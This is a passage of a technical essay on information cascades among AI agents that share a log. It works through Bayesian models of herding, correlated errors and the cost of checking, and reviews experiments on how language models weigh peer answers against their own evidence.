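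Researchers have measured such correlations by having several models judge the same material separately. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which made nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones and the first five equivalent to 1.96. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models looking for software packages that use cryptography provide about 1.6 independent evaluations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of about 0.2, with ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. All three studies measured judgements. Agents that run different kinds of test may well have less correlated errors, but an operator would have to measure the correlation.

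Correlation weakens the evidence behind a cascade but doesn't necessarily prevent one. In the debugging case with ρ = 0.6, the first two tests are both wrong 21.6% of the time, compared with 9% if they are independent, and both right 61.6% of the time. A reader who sees two matching entries should therefore be 74% sure they are right, compared with 84% if the tests were independent. If Agent 3 has a contrary test whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the matching entries are still 55% likely to be right, so copying them is still the better choice.

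A majority vote can also miss a correct answer held by a minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, far more than the majority vote got right, but nobody could tell from the vote counts which model was correct.

A more accurate model may not make a wrong cascade less likely if the agents share its judgement. Suppose all the agents are copies of one model, form the same first impression from the incident report, and then each run an independent test with *p* = 0.7. Because every agent knows that the others share the impression, it works like the operator's hint in the last section. If such impressions are right 69% of the time, agents still act on their tests at first, and the risk of a wrong cascade is 19.6%. If they are right 71% of the time, the impression outweighs any single test. Every agent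 then writes down the impression, no test result enters the log, and the group is wrong 29% of the time. The group does better than it did at 69% only when the impressions are right more than 80% of the time.

Similar reversals occur when some agents rely on the model's shared judgement, the rest have independent evidence, and readers can't tell the two groups apart. If the shared judgement is less accurate than the independent evidence, the agents that rely on it soon follow the log instead. Wider use of the model then raises the risk of a wrong cascade, because a run of matching entries mixes separate confirmations with repetitions of one source. If the shared judgement is accurate enough, an agent that holds it will contradict the log when the two disagree. This reveals the judgement to everyone, and the group ends up wrong exactly as often as the model. Between these cases, a small improvement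 in the model can make the risk jump. Ideal readers have some protection because they know that a long run may be one judgement repeated, so they give more weight to their own evidence.

### What checking costs

Tests are free in the binary model. Suppose instead that each test costs even a fraction of a cent. Agent 1 has no other evidence, so it pays for a test and writes "database". Agent 2 would also write "database" if its own test agreed, and if the test disagreed, the odds would be even and "database" would still be as good a guess as "cache". Since the test can't improve its chances of being right, Agent 2 skips it and copies Agent 1's entry, and every later agent does the same. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this argument to show that the group runs only one test if testing has any cost, however small. At *p* = 0.7, the group is then wrong 30% of the time.

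A more accurate test only delays the point at which checking stops being worthwhile. If the answer the log supports is right with probability *b* and a test is right with probability *q*, running the test improves an agent's accuracy by *q* − *b* when *q* is larger, and by nothing otherwise. A test that is right 95% of the time adds about ten percentage points when the log's answer is 84.5% likely to be right, and nothing when it is 99% likely. Even unbounded signals and finely graded entries don't guarantee learning if every check takes at least some fixed amount of effort, because the remaining doubt eventually becomes too small to justify that effort.

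Reading also takes effort, for example when an operator stores the full test output in files and puts only verdicts and links in the log. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who can pay a small fee to learn a predecessor's reasons, and find that wrong cascades still occur, because at some point the latest choice looks reliable enough to follow without paying.

Groups whose members skip checks to save effort can even do worse than individuals working alone. Suppose Agent 2 misreads Agent 1's verdict 5% of the time, perhaps because a summary garbled it. Agent 2 is then right 68% of the time if it copies the verdict and 70% of the time if it runs its own test. If skipping the test is worth losing two percentage points of accuracy, Agent 2 still copies. Later agents that depend on the same garbled summary do no better.

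The operator largely determines how easily software agents can check the log, by limiting their steps, time and tokens. The operator can also require every agent to run a test before it writes, which removes the choice of whether to check, the source of the problem in the economic model. If the instructions leave that choice to the agent and reward speed, the agent has little reason to check entries that are stated confidently.

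### Whether anyone finds out who was right

In the basic model, people never see how their predecessors' choices turned out, but debugging agents often can. If Agent 4 repairs the database and orders still fail, that failure is evidence that doesn't depend on any agent's opinion.

Imperfect feedback can break a cascade. Suppose orders recover 80% of the time after the right repair and 20% of the time after the wrong one. A database repair is then four times as likely to fail if the cache is at fault. If an agent records the failure, the public belief that the database is at fault drops from 84% to 58%, and the next agent whose test points to the cache will write "cache". Repeated repair attempts would soon expose a wrong diagnosis.

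However, agents mostly learn from outcomes about the options they try. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case where option A pays either 1 or −1, option B pays either 2 or −2, and everyone learns an option's payoff once somebody has tried it. If the early evidence favours A, and A pays 1, people may stay with it forever even if B would have paid 2. Agents could get stuck in the same way if restarting the database stops the failures for an hour. Each agent would truthfully record a success, and none would have a reason to examine the cache.

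More precise feedback may even make a wrong cascade more likely. The same survey describes a model of online reviews in which this can happen, because an early favourable review of one of two products stops people from exploring the other. Learning can also fail if people see outcomes without the actions that produced them, so a log entry that reads "fixed" should say what the repair was.

For many tasks, the outcome arrives after the run has ended or never arrives. Agents that summarise research, classify documents or assess a legal question usually get no feedback when their answer is wrong, so their logs fit well with the theory's assumption that agents don't see how earlier choices turned out.

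### A theorem about language-model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy proved a version of the cascade result for agents that use language models. In their design, a language model reads a text and reduces it to a simple observation, such as whether the text contains hate speech. A separate program, called a Bayesian engine, combines this observation with the public belief and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Later agents see the action. They showed that, with probability 1, such agents enter an information cascade after a finite number of steps and all take the same action from then on.

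The paper illustrates this with agents built on Mixtral-8x7B, which try to decide whether a user spreads hate speech. The model's observations were right 80% of the time. Both runs shown in the paper ended in a cascade, and one of the cascades was wrong. A wrong cascade can therefore happen in such a system, but two runs are too few to estimate how often.

The theorem predicts that the agents will stop learning, though they may still be right. It applies only to logs that meet its assumptions. It assumes that agents choose from a finite set of actions, as they do when they write bare verdicts, and that each agent gets one of a finite set of observations. If some of those observations were conclusive in each direction, a wrong cascade could not last, by Smith and Sørensen's result. The theorem also assumes that each agent makes a fresh observation without using any resources, and that no agent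 sees the outcome of an earlier action.

Unlike the 1992 models, the theorem allows each agent to also see the private observations of a fixed number of agents just before it. Many systems work roughly like this, keeping recent test output in full and reducing older entries to conclusions. Such a window makes cascades harder to start. If an agent with *p* = 0.7 can see four earlier results as well as its own, the older entries have to justify a belief of 98.6% before they outweigh five contrary results. With no shared results, a belief above 70% is enough. The theorem implies that the log will still eventually reach this higher threshold. Jain and Krishnamurthy also extend the result to a chain in which each agent works from text that the previous one generated, much as agents do when they read successive summaries.

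The theory assumes that agents act in a fixed order. Agents that act whenever they are ready can have a different problem, called data incest. An agent posts an observation, others build it into the shared belief, and the agent later takes that belief as new evidence, so it counts its own observation twice. This mistake is easier to make when log entries are unsigned.

The most important assumption is that agents use a Bayesian engine. An ordinary language-model agent reads the log as text, without a separate program to work out which entries are copies. The theorem applies to it only to the extent that its behaviour resembles Bayes' rule.

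| Condition in the theory | Does it hold for a shared log? | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see earlier entries | Usually, if the entries exist before an agent starts; otherwise it depends on when the agent looks | Agents' evidence stays independent, but they can't learn from each other |
| Entries show choices and hide evidence | Yes for bare verdicts and many summaries; no for full test output or exact probabilities | Contrary results stay visible, and learning can continue |
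| Private signals are bounded | Yes for impressions and noisy tests; no where an agent can prove the answer either way | Decisive evidence eventually ends a wrong cascade, if readers recognise it |
| Private signals are independent | Doubtful for agents built on the same or similar models | Matching entries contain less evidence than they seem to, and a wrong cascade is usually more likely |
| Private signals are free | Rarely, unless the operator requires and pays for every test | Agents stop checking, and a single early entry can decide the outcome |
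| Nobody sees outcomes | Yes for most reports and classifications; often no for repairs and other actions with visible results | Agents can correct errors about the options they try, but may never try the best one |

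## Measuring how far an agent trusts earlier entries over its own evidence

Most language-model agents read a log without a Bayesian engine, so finding out how much weight they give to earlier entries requires an experiment. An experimenter gives an agent a private signal of known precision and a history of earlier choices, works out the best choice with Bayes' rule, and compares it with the agent's choice. Repeating this with different histories and precisions shows whether the agent leans towards the log or its own evidence.

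### The basic test

Suppose the experimenter tells an agent that diagnostic tests are right 70% of the time, that its own test points to the cache, and that two earlier agents ran separate tests and wrote "database". This puts the agent in Agent 3's position, so it should write "database" despite its own test. With only one earlier entry, or none, it could follow its test.

An agent's switching odds measure how far it trusts the log over its own evidence. These are the odds against its private signal, given all the evidence, at which it abandons that signal. A Bayesian reader switches at one to one, as soon as its signal is more likely to be wrong than right. An agent that holds out until the odds against its signal reach five to one trusts itself too much, while one that switches when its signal is still three times as likely to be right as wrong trusts the log too much.

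*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* reports this kind of test in three settings. The signal in the medical task was a symptom that identified the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time. In the legal task it was a feature of the case that was right 55% of the time, and in the investment task it was a fact about a start-up that was right 70% of the time. If three advisers who judged independently all contradict the signal, their answer has an 80% chance of being right in the medical task, 60% in the legal task and 84% in the investment task. A model that considered only how many advisers disagreed with the signal would respond the same way in all three tasks.

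These probabilities would drop to 67%, 55% and 70% if the advisers chose one after another, because a rational third adviser would have copied the first two. If the experimenter doesn't say what the advisers could see, the question has no defined right answer.

Real logs seldom record how reliable their entries are. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reproduces this uncertainty in a task with two urns. The model gets one coloured chip from the chosen urn, and a simulated reporter announces the colour of another. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this and has to estimate the reporter's reliability separately from its answer about the urn. With both answers, an experimenter can tell a model that overrates its source from one that rates the source correctly but combines the evidence badly.

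Such a report should count for less than a chip the model received itself. If 70% of the chips in an urn are red, the reporter announces red with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the report is worth as much as a test with a precision of 62%.

### Bayesian, naive and noisy readers

The naive reader comes from *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010), which studied people who assume that everyone before them relied on private evidence alone. Suppose six agents in a row have written "database" and their tests had a precision of 0.7. A Bayesian reader counts two test results, while a naive reader counts six.

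| The next agent's own evidence | Probability of a database fault, Bayesian reader | Probability of a database fault, naive reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| A 70% test that points to the cache | 70.0% | 98.6% |
| A 90% test that points to the cache | 37.7% | 94.7% |

The Bayesian and naive readers make the same choice with a 70% test, but with a 90% test only the Bayesian reader switches to "cache". Asking the readers for probabilities would also tell them apart.

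A good control is a log with six entries and no copies, such as database, cache, database, cache, database, database. Every agent in this log followed its own test, so both readers reach 84.5%.

Naive readers can reach a false conclusion even from a log of exact probabilities, which would preserve all the evidence for Bayesian readers. Suppose that the first two tests point to the database, the next three point to the cache, and each agent treats every earlier probability as a separate finding. Agent 1 writes 70% for the database and Agent 2 writes 84%. Agent 3 should write 70%, but it counts the first test twice and writes 84%. Agent 4 writes 97%. Agent 5 counts the first test eight times and writes 99.9%, when the correct figure is 30%. Eyster and Rabin found that naive readers can become almost certain of a false answer even in settings where rational readers would never settle on one.

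Whether naive reading is a mistake depends on how the earlier agents behaved. If all six ignored each other and recorded their own results, the log contains six tests, and 99.4% is correct. A fair benchmark therefore has to account for their behavior.

A noisy reader sometimes makes the worse choice, and does so more often when the two options look almost equally good. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, modelled this with a rule that in the debugging case becomes

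P(write "database") = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2*b* − 1)))

Here *b* is the agent's probability that the database is at fault, after taking its own test result into account. λ measures how reliably the agent picks the likelier answer. At λ = 0 it picks either answer with equal probability, and at very high values it almost always picks the likelier one.

Suppose λ is 5 and the log alone gives the database a probability of 84.5%. An agent whose test agrees with the log writes "cache" 1.4% of the time, and one whose test disagrees writes it 12% of the time. A "cache" entry is therefore evidence that its writer's test pointed to the cache, and it lowers the public belief in the database to about 74%. The next agent whose test points to the cache then writes "cache" 38% of the time. Each further "database" entry also raises the odds of the database, by about 5%.

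Errors of this kind can break cascades. In experiments by Goeree and colleagues, with sequences of up to 40 people, cascades repeatedly formed, collapsed and formed again. Reversals more often went from the wrong answer to the right one than the other way round.

Random output from a language model doesn't guarantee the same benefit. *Learning to Unlearn* points out that random deviations restore information only if they depend on private signals. If an agent writes a random component name 5% of the time, regardless of its test result, those entries add errors to the log but no evidence.

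### How people do on the test

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports the first experiment to produce cascades. Much as in the classroom demonstration, six students took turns drawing from an urn and announcing a guess. Each draw pointed to the correct answer two times in three. In 56 rounds, the early announcements were lopsided enough for a cascade to be possible, and one formed in 41 of them (73%).

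In this design, a student whose draw conflicts with two earlier announcements faces odds of two to one against the draw. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this type and found that, on average, people went against their own signal only when the odds against it exceeded about two to one. Weizsäcker calculated those odds from how often each choice had turned out to be right, given how participants actually behaved. When following others was the better choice, participants earned 53% of the possible reward, little more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

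The literature review in *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2013 reanalysis of more data also found that people overweight their own signals, but less than Weizsäcker had estimated. A 2022 study found the overweighting only when the private signal conflicts with what others did.

People also miscount the evidence in other people's choices. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which participants chose four at a time. Everyone in the second group had already taken the first group's choices into account, so adding up the second group's choices counted the first group's evidence four times. A Bayesian reader would subtract the surplus, but participants rarely did. On average, they would have done better to ignore everyone else. Agents face the same problem when an operator starts them in batches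 of four, all reading the same log.

Copying can still help people who find the evidence hard to process. In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, groups of eight students spent 20 rounds guessing which of two urns was in use, with draws that were right 60% of the time. All groups saw every member's draws, and some also saw every member's past guesses. The guesses added no evidence, but the groups that saw them chose the best answer more often. Participants relied on the guesses mostly when the draws were nearly balanced and therefore hard to judge.

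### Models that trusted their own signals

The language-model experiment most like these urn games comes from the US Federal Reserve. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro by repeating a study that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009. The participants in the original study were 32 finance professionals in London.

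Eight agents trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. A white signal points to 100 and a blue signal to 0, and each signal is right 70% of the time. In each round, every agent sees the price and the earlier trades, then states whether it would buy, sell or do nothing for each signal color. A computer then picks one agent and carries out its choice for the signal it actually received. Because each agent commits to a choice for both signals, the researchers could observe cascades directly by looking for agents that ignore their signal, such as those that would buy on either color.

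Hansen and Lee ran three versions, which differ in how much the price responds to trades. Cipriani and Guarino had run the first two with professionals.

| How the price responds to trades | Followed own signal: models | Followed own signal: professionals | Same trade on either signal: models | Same trade on either signal: professionals | Decisions in which following others was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
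| Fully | 61% | 46% | 9% | 19% | None |
| Slowly | 97% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 37% |
| Not at all | Over 99% | Not tested | 0% | Not tested | 38% |

The paper summarizes this as cascade trading in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals', although the human figure was 12% in the second version. Most of the models' remaining decisions partly followed the signal, for example by buying on white and doing nothing on blue.

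The models behind these averages differed widely. When the price responded fully, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions, Claude 3.7 in 71%, Nova Pro in 38% and Claude 3.5 in 37%. Each model played only four sequences of eight rounds, so the percentages come from very few histories.

In the models' cascades, every agent that ignored its signal traded against the crowd rather than herding with it. Their explanations suggest that they often did so because they treated their own signal as the only evidence. For example, after sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, one agent argued that a blue signal still implied a value of 30, so buying was profitable. It ignored what the sales implied about the asset's value. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.7 to classify such explanations, and it judged that in about 63% of them the agent valued the asset from its own signal alone. The agent took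 account of market trends or earlier trades in 10% to 24% of explanations, depending on the version.

The models changed their behaviour in another set of runs, where the researchers added a note telling them what to do whenever following the crowd was the most profitable choice. With a fixed price, Llama 3 and both Claude models then followed the crowd every time it was best to do so, while Nova Pro did so about a quarter of the time. With a slowly changing price, the four models together followed the crowd in 58% of the cases where it was best. The note also led some agents to follow the crowd when it wasn't profitable. Because the note gave away the answer, these runs measure how well the models follow an instruction more than how well they read a history.

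Colour labels also mattered. Replacing white with green and blue with red made little difference on average. But when red stood for good news and green for bad, the models followed their signals in only 20% of decisions with a fully responsive price, 51% with a slow one and 23% with a fixed one. Claude 3.5 did the opposite of what its signal implied in every decision. With the fixed price, Llama 3 always chose the same trade for both signals. Claude 3.7, the newest of the four, behaved much as before. A debugging tool that prints "success" when it reproduces a fault could mislead an agent in the same way.

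### Why a market is unlike a log

Prices explain much of the difference between this task and a shared log. Suppose two agents have bought and the price has fully adjusted to 84.5, the asset's expected value given two good signals. An agent with a blue signal should value the asset at 70 and therefore sell, even though it thinks the asset is more likely to be worth 100 than 0. The price already reflects the evidence in the earlier trades, so the agent can profit only from what it knows beyond that.

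An agent that writes in a log isn't trading against a market price, so it gets no extra reward for being right when others are wrong. With the same evidence, its best entry is "database". An agent that behaves perfectly in the first version of the market could therefore be just as prone to cascades in a log as any Bayesian reader.

When the price responds slowly, following others can be profitable. After two purchases the price is only about 58, while an agent with a blue signal should value the asset at about 69 and buy. The third version has a fixed price, which gives it the same structure as the simple binary model. Once one side is two trades ahead, the odds against a contrary signal are therefore at least 2.3 to one. Professionals didn't play this version. At such odds, Weizsäcker's participants would on average have switched to following others, but the four models almost never did.

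The fixed-price result is therefore evidence that these models can trust a history too little. Agents like these would rarely start a cascade, and later readers could still infer their signals from their entries. But each agent would be right only 70% of the time, however much evidence the log contained. The models may also have stuck to their signals because the task was about trading. Nearly all their explanations compared the price with an expected value, which an agent diagnosing a fault would have no reason to do.

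### Models that gave way to their peers

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had GPT-4o mini answer multiple-choice questions, showed it another agent's answer, and asked again. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the other agent chose the option the model had ranked second, 29% of the time when the other agent chose the option it had ranked last, and 3% of the time when the two agreed.

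The model changed its answer most often when its self-confidence was low and its perceived confidence in the peer was high. Self-confidence is the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and perceived confidence is mainly the probability it had assigned to the peer's answer before seeing the peer's choice. A Bayesian reader would show the same pattern, because weak evidence is enough to reverse a close decision.

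Descriptions of the peer had a smaller effect. The model changed its answer 51% of the time for a peer with a graduate degree and 46% of the time for one with a high-school diploma. It changed its answer 55% of the time for an expert in the subject of the question and 48% of the time for an expert in something else.

It's hard to say how many of these changes were mistakes, since the experiment had no private signal of known precision. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of academic questions, GPT-4o mini was right only 45% of the time when working alone, and it changed its answer 51% of the time. Switching about half the time is reasonable for an agent that disagrees with an equally reliable peer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was right 93% of the time and changed only 9% of its answers. Overall accuracy fell from 49% to 45%, but the design made a loss likely because whenever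 the model's first choice was right, the option it ranked second was wrong.

The format of the peers' answers affected the model in ways that Bayes' rule doesn't justify. When the prompt gave only the number or percentage of peers behind each answer, the model usually kept its own answer if most peers agreed with it. When the prompt included the peers' reasons, the model changed its answer more often on factual questions (30% of the time, compared with 21–22% for the other formats), and the number of peers hardly mattered. The model also changed its answer more often when the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first. Telling it to be stubborn or agreeable had little or no effect.

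*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how often peers lead a model to abandon a right answer and how often they lead it to correct a wrong one. The study tested four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw the answers of six simulated peers without any reasons, and answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six chose the same wrong option. Corrections rose much less, from 32.7% of wrong answers when the peers were divided to 51.5% when all six were right.

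The comparison exaggerates the asymmetry, however. The divided group already favored the right answer, since three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Moving from that group to six correct peers adds three votes to an existing lead, whereas moving to six wrong peers reverses the lead. The questions a model had got wrong were probably also harder.

The models differed too much for an average to describe them. Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers almost regardless of whether they were right, giving up 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B gave up 18.4% and corrected 5.0%. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 79.6% and corrected 59.0%, while Mistral 7B gave up 61.3% and corrected 39.9%.

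Even when all six peers said they were unsure, the models changed 25.3% of their answers, and Llama and Mistral changed about 44%, so some revisions had nothing to do with what the peers believed. An experimenter should therefore also measure how often an agent changes its answer when it is simply asked again.

When all six peers chose the same wrong option, 56.8% of initially wrong answers also switched to it. In a log, this would look like new agreement among agents that had first made different mistakes.

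Asking the models to reason step by step, or to reflect before settling on an answer, made them stick more firmly to their first answers, whether right or wrong. When peers were unanimously wrong, step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5%, and reflection reduced it to 41.2%. Both also made the models less likely to accept a correction. With reflection, helpful revision fell from 52.7% to 33.4% when peers were unanimously correct.

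### Working out what earlier agents knew

An agent that reads a log also has to infer what its predecessors knew, and sometimes what it means that they wrote nothing. Kremer and Debo (2016) tested this kind of inference in people with a queue experiment. Four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase lengthens the wait for the next buyer. In one condition, nobody knows the product's quality. In the other, each consumer has a 50% chance of knowing it. If some consumers are informed, the rest should take a long wait as a good sign and a short wait as a bad one. The experiment found both effects.

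Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated the experiment with 11 language models, and none reproduced both effects. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini recognized only that a short wait was a bad sign. After a one-week wait, GPT-4's uninformed consumers always bought when nobody was informed, but only 12% of the time when others might be. At longer waits they rarely bought in either condition. Qwen2.5 32B and 72B recognized only that a long wait was a good sign. After a three-week wait, the 32B model bought 1% of the time when nobody was informed and 51% of the time when others might be, but it bought almost every time after a one-week wait.

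Some small models failed at an easier step. Informed consumers know what the product is worth, so they can compare two payoffs without inferring anything. Llama 3.2 3B picked the better payoff just 39% of the time, so the other agents could learn very little from its purchases. A group can therefore fail to learn from its record because of the agents that write it as well as those that read it.

The short wait corresponds to a missing log entry. An agent that finds nothing about the cache in the log has to decide whether nobody checked it or several agents checked it and saw nothing worth recording. The queue results give little reason to expect agents to interpret such a gap consistently, at least with models of this age.

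### Why the results conflict

In most of the trading experiment, an agent does well by acting on what others don't know, whereas in a quiz or when debugging with a shared log, it needs only the right answer.

The experiments also differ in how explicit the private evidence is. Hansen and Lee's agents received a signal and were told it was 70% accurate, so they could calculate the odds. In the quizzes, a model's private evidence was its own opinion, and nobody told it how often such opinions were right. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o a sample of balls, stated all the probabilities, and asked which of two cages the balls came from. It came closer to the best possible success rate than people did. But in the quizzes run by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o changed 44% of its answers when a single peer named GPT-4o's second choice.

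A debugging agent is somewhere in between. It can quote its test output, but it rarely knows how often such a test misleads. Stating that rate in the prompt may change how the agent reads the log, so an experimenter should run the agent both with and without it.

How a message is labelled can matter as much as the evidence in it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) relabelled a peer's message as the model's own earlier answer without changing its text. This raised the message's influence by 0.75 logits in a Qwen model, 1.09 in a Llama model and 1.30 in a Gemma model, which multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. The study also found that most of a peer's influence came from its reasoning rather than its stated answer. Unsigned entries in a log make it easy for an agent to mistake a peer's entry for its own, especially if the instructions present the log as the agent's own workspace,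 as they did in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues.

Newer models calculate better, but they aren't clearly harder to sway. Mu and colleagues found that in the task with balls and cages, GPT-3.5 did worse than people, GPT-4 about as well and GPT-4o slightly better, while o1, a model trained to reason at length, came close to perfect. Yet in the quizzes, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini both changed their answers 45% of the time. All these models are old as of October 2026.

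| Study | Models tested | Release dates |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Nova Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2024 to February 2025 |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Qu and colleagues | Mistral 7B v0.3, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | May to September 2024 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, three Llama 3 models, four Qwen2.5 models, DeepSeek-V3 | 2022 to December 2024 |
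| Mu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 | 2022 to 2024 |

The newest model in the table is about 18 months old. Zhang and colleagues also left out models built for extended reasoning, which many agents now use. An operator can't take an agent's switching odds from any of these studies and has to measure them with the model, instructions and log format the agent will use. About 100 runs per condition give a choice rate to within ten percentage points. The conditions should include an empty log, a log of independent entries and a log of the same length that consists mostly of copies. Also varying the share of false entries would show the agent's copy function.

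## Testing whether groups of agents lock in early choices

Showing a single agent a fixed set of peer answers measures how easily those answers influence it, but leaves out the feedback loop that lock-in requires. To include the loop, an experimenter has to let agents act in sequence, with each one reading the shared log and adding its own choice.

The experimenter also has to run the sequence several times from an empty record. If a group agrees on "database" once, early entries may have caused the agreement, or these agents may always reach that answer. Only differences between runs can show that the outcome depended on how a run began. A few runs may not be enough. If the risk of a wrong cascade is 15.5% per run, there is a 26% chance that eight runs will include none, and it takes 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

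### When a majority feeds on itself

In the simplest version of the loop, agents have no evidence favoring any option. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had agents choose between two options with arbitrary labels and no right answer. Every agent started with a random choice. Then, one at a time, randomly picked agents saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not instructed to agree.

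The lead of one option over the other is *m*, the difference between their numbers of supporters divided by the size of the group. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent picked the first option followed the same curve:

P(first option) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The researchers call β the majority force. At β = 0, agents choose at random, and at very high values they always join the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that *m* = 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent joins the majority 55% of the time, which is less than 60%, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 2, the next agent joins it 69% of the time, and the lead tends to grow until about 98% of the group agrees. The dividing line is β = 1, and below it agents can lean towards the majority without the group locking in.

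The same line applies when each agent writes to the log only once, because an option's share of the entries grows only if new agents choose it at a higher rate than its current share.

Complete agreement requires a stronger pull. The threshold for β is about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group below the threshold will usually contain at least one dissenter.

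In groups of 50, agents built on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while those built on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, the majority force, which is an agent's tendency to follow the majority, weakened as groups grew. The largest group that could reliably agree had about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, about 80 with GPT-4o and about 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

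These agents had no information except each other's choices, so they lost nothing by following the majority. The result shows that a feedback loop can turn a chance choice into a convention. ScienceAlert gives the example of agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code they share. An experiment can only test whether agents would also set aside their own judgement if it gives them something to judge.

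### The Music Lab experiment with language models

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts published an experiment called Music Lab, in which people listened to unfamiliar songs online and could download the ones they liked. Each participant entered one of nine separate "worlds" containing the same 48 songs. In eight worlds, participants saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and in the ninth they did not. Songs that took an early lead tended to keep it, even if independent listeners had a low opinion of them, and different songs became the most popular in different worlds.

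Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the experiment for language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from its training data, and gave the agents titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent started. In debugging, the songs would correspond to 48 suspect components, each agent would have time to inspect four, and the counts would show how many earlier agents had blamed each component.

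The researchers ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models:

| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What each agent saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles ordered by count, with counts |

That makes 168,480 agents in all. The independent world supplies each model's independent baseline.

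### Three measures of lock-in

All three measures start from a song's share of the recommendations in its world. Divergence measures how far the shares in an influence world have moved from the independent baseline:

Divergence = Σ *p*(*i*) ln[*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)]

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of song *i* in the influence world and *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world. The researchers add half a recommendation to every song's count because a song with no recommendations in the independent world would otherwise make the sum infinite. Divergence is zero if every song has the same share in both worlds.

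Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs.

Suppose there are only two songs, each gets half the independent recommendations, and in each influence world one song gets 80%. Divergence is then 0.19, whichever song wins. If the same song wins in all eight worlds, unpredictability is zero, and showing the counts simply favoured that song. If each song wins in four worlds, unpredictability is 0.34, because the early choices decided which song won.

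To test for self-correction, the researchers split the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half. For each half, they rank the songs by how many recommendations each received in that half and correlate the ranking with the independent one. If the correlation is higher in the later half, the group has moved back towards its independent judgement.

### How the models compared with people

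Averaged over the models, divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Divergence was higher under strong influence for 12 of the 13 models, but ordering the list by popularity affected people even more, so the gap narrowed. Part of the human effect probably came from position alone. People tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, whereas most of the models picked almost evenly from the whole list. The comparison under weak influence avoids this problem because the order was uninformative.

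Unpredictability averaged 0.0028 without influence and 0.0239 under strong influence. The second figure means that a song's share differed by 2.4 percentage points between two typical worlds, which is more than the average song's whole share (2.1%). Every model was less predictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

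Hashemi and colleagues tested how much the earliest choices mattered by correlating each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents in the same world. Some correlation would appear without any influence, since agents built on one model tend to like the same songs. But if shared taste were the only cause, song shares in the independent world would be the better predictor, because they come from 1,440 agents and are much less noisy than shares from 30. In most of the influence worlds, the first 30 agents predicted better.

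| Population | Weak influence: match with independent world | Weak influence: first 30 with later agents | Strong influence: match with independent world | Strong influence: first 30 with later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
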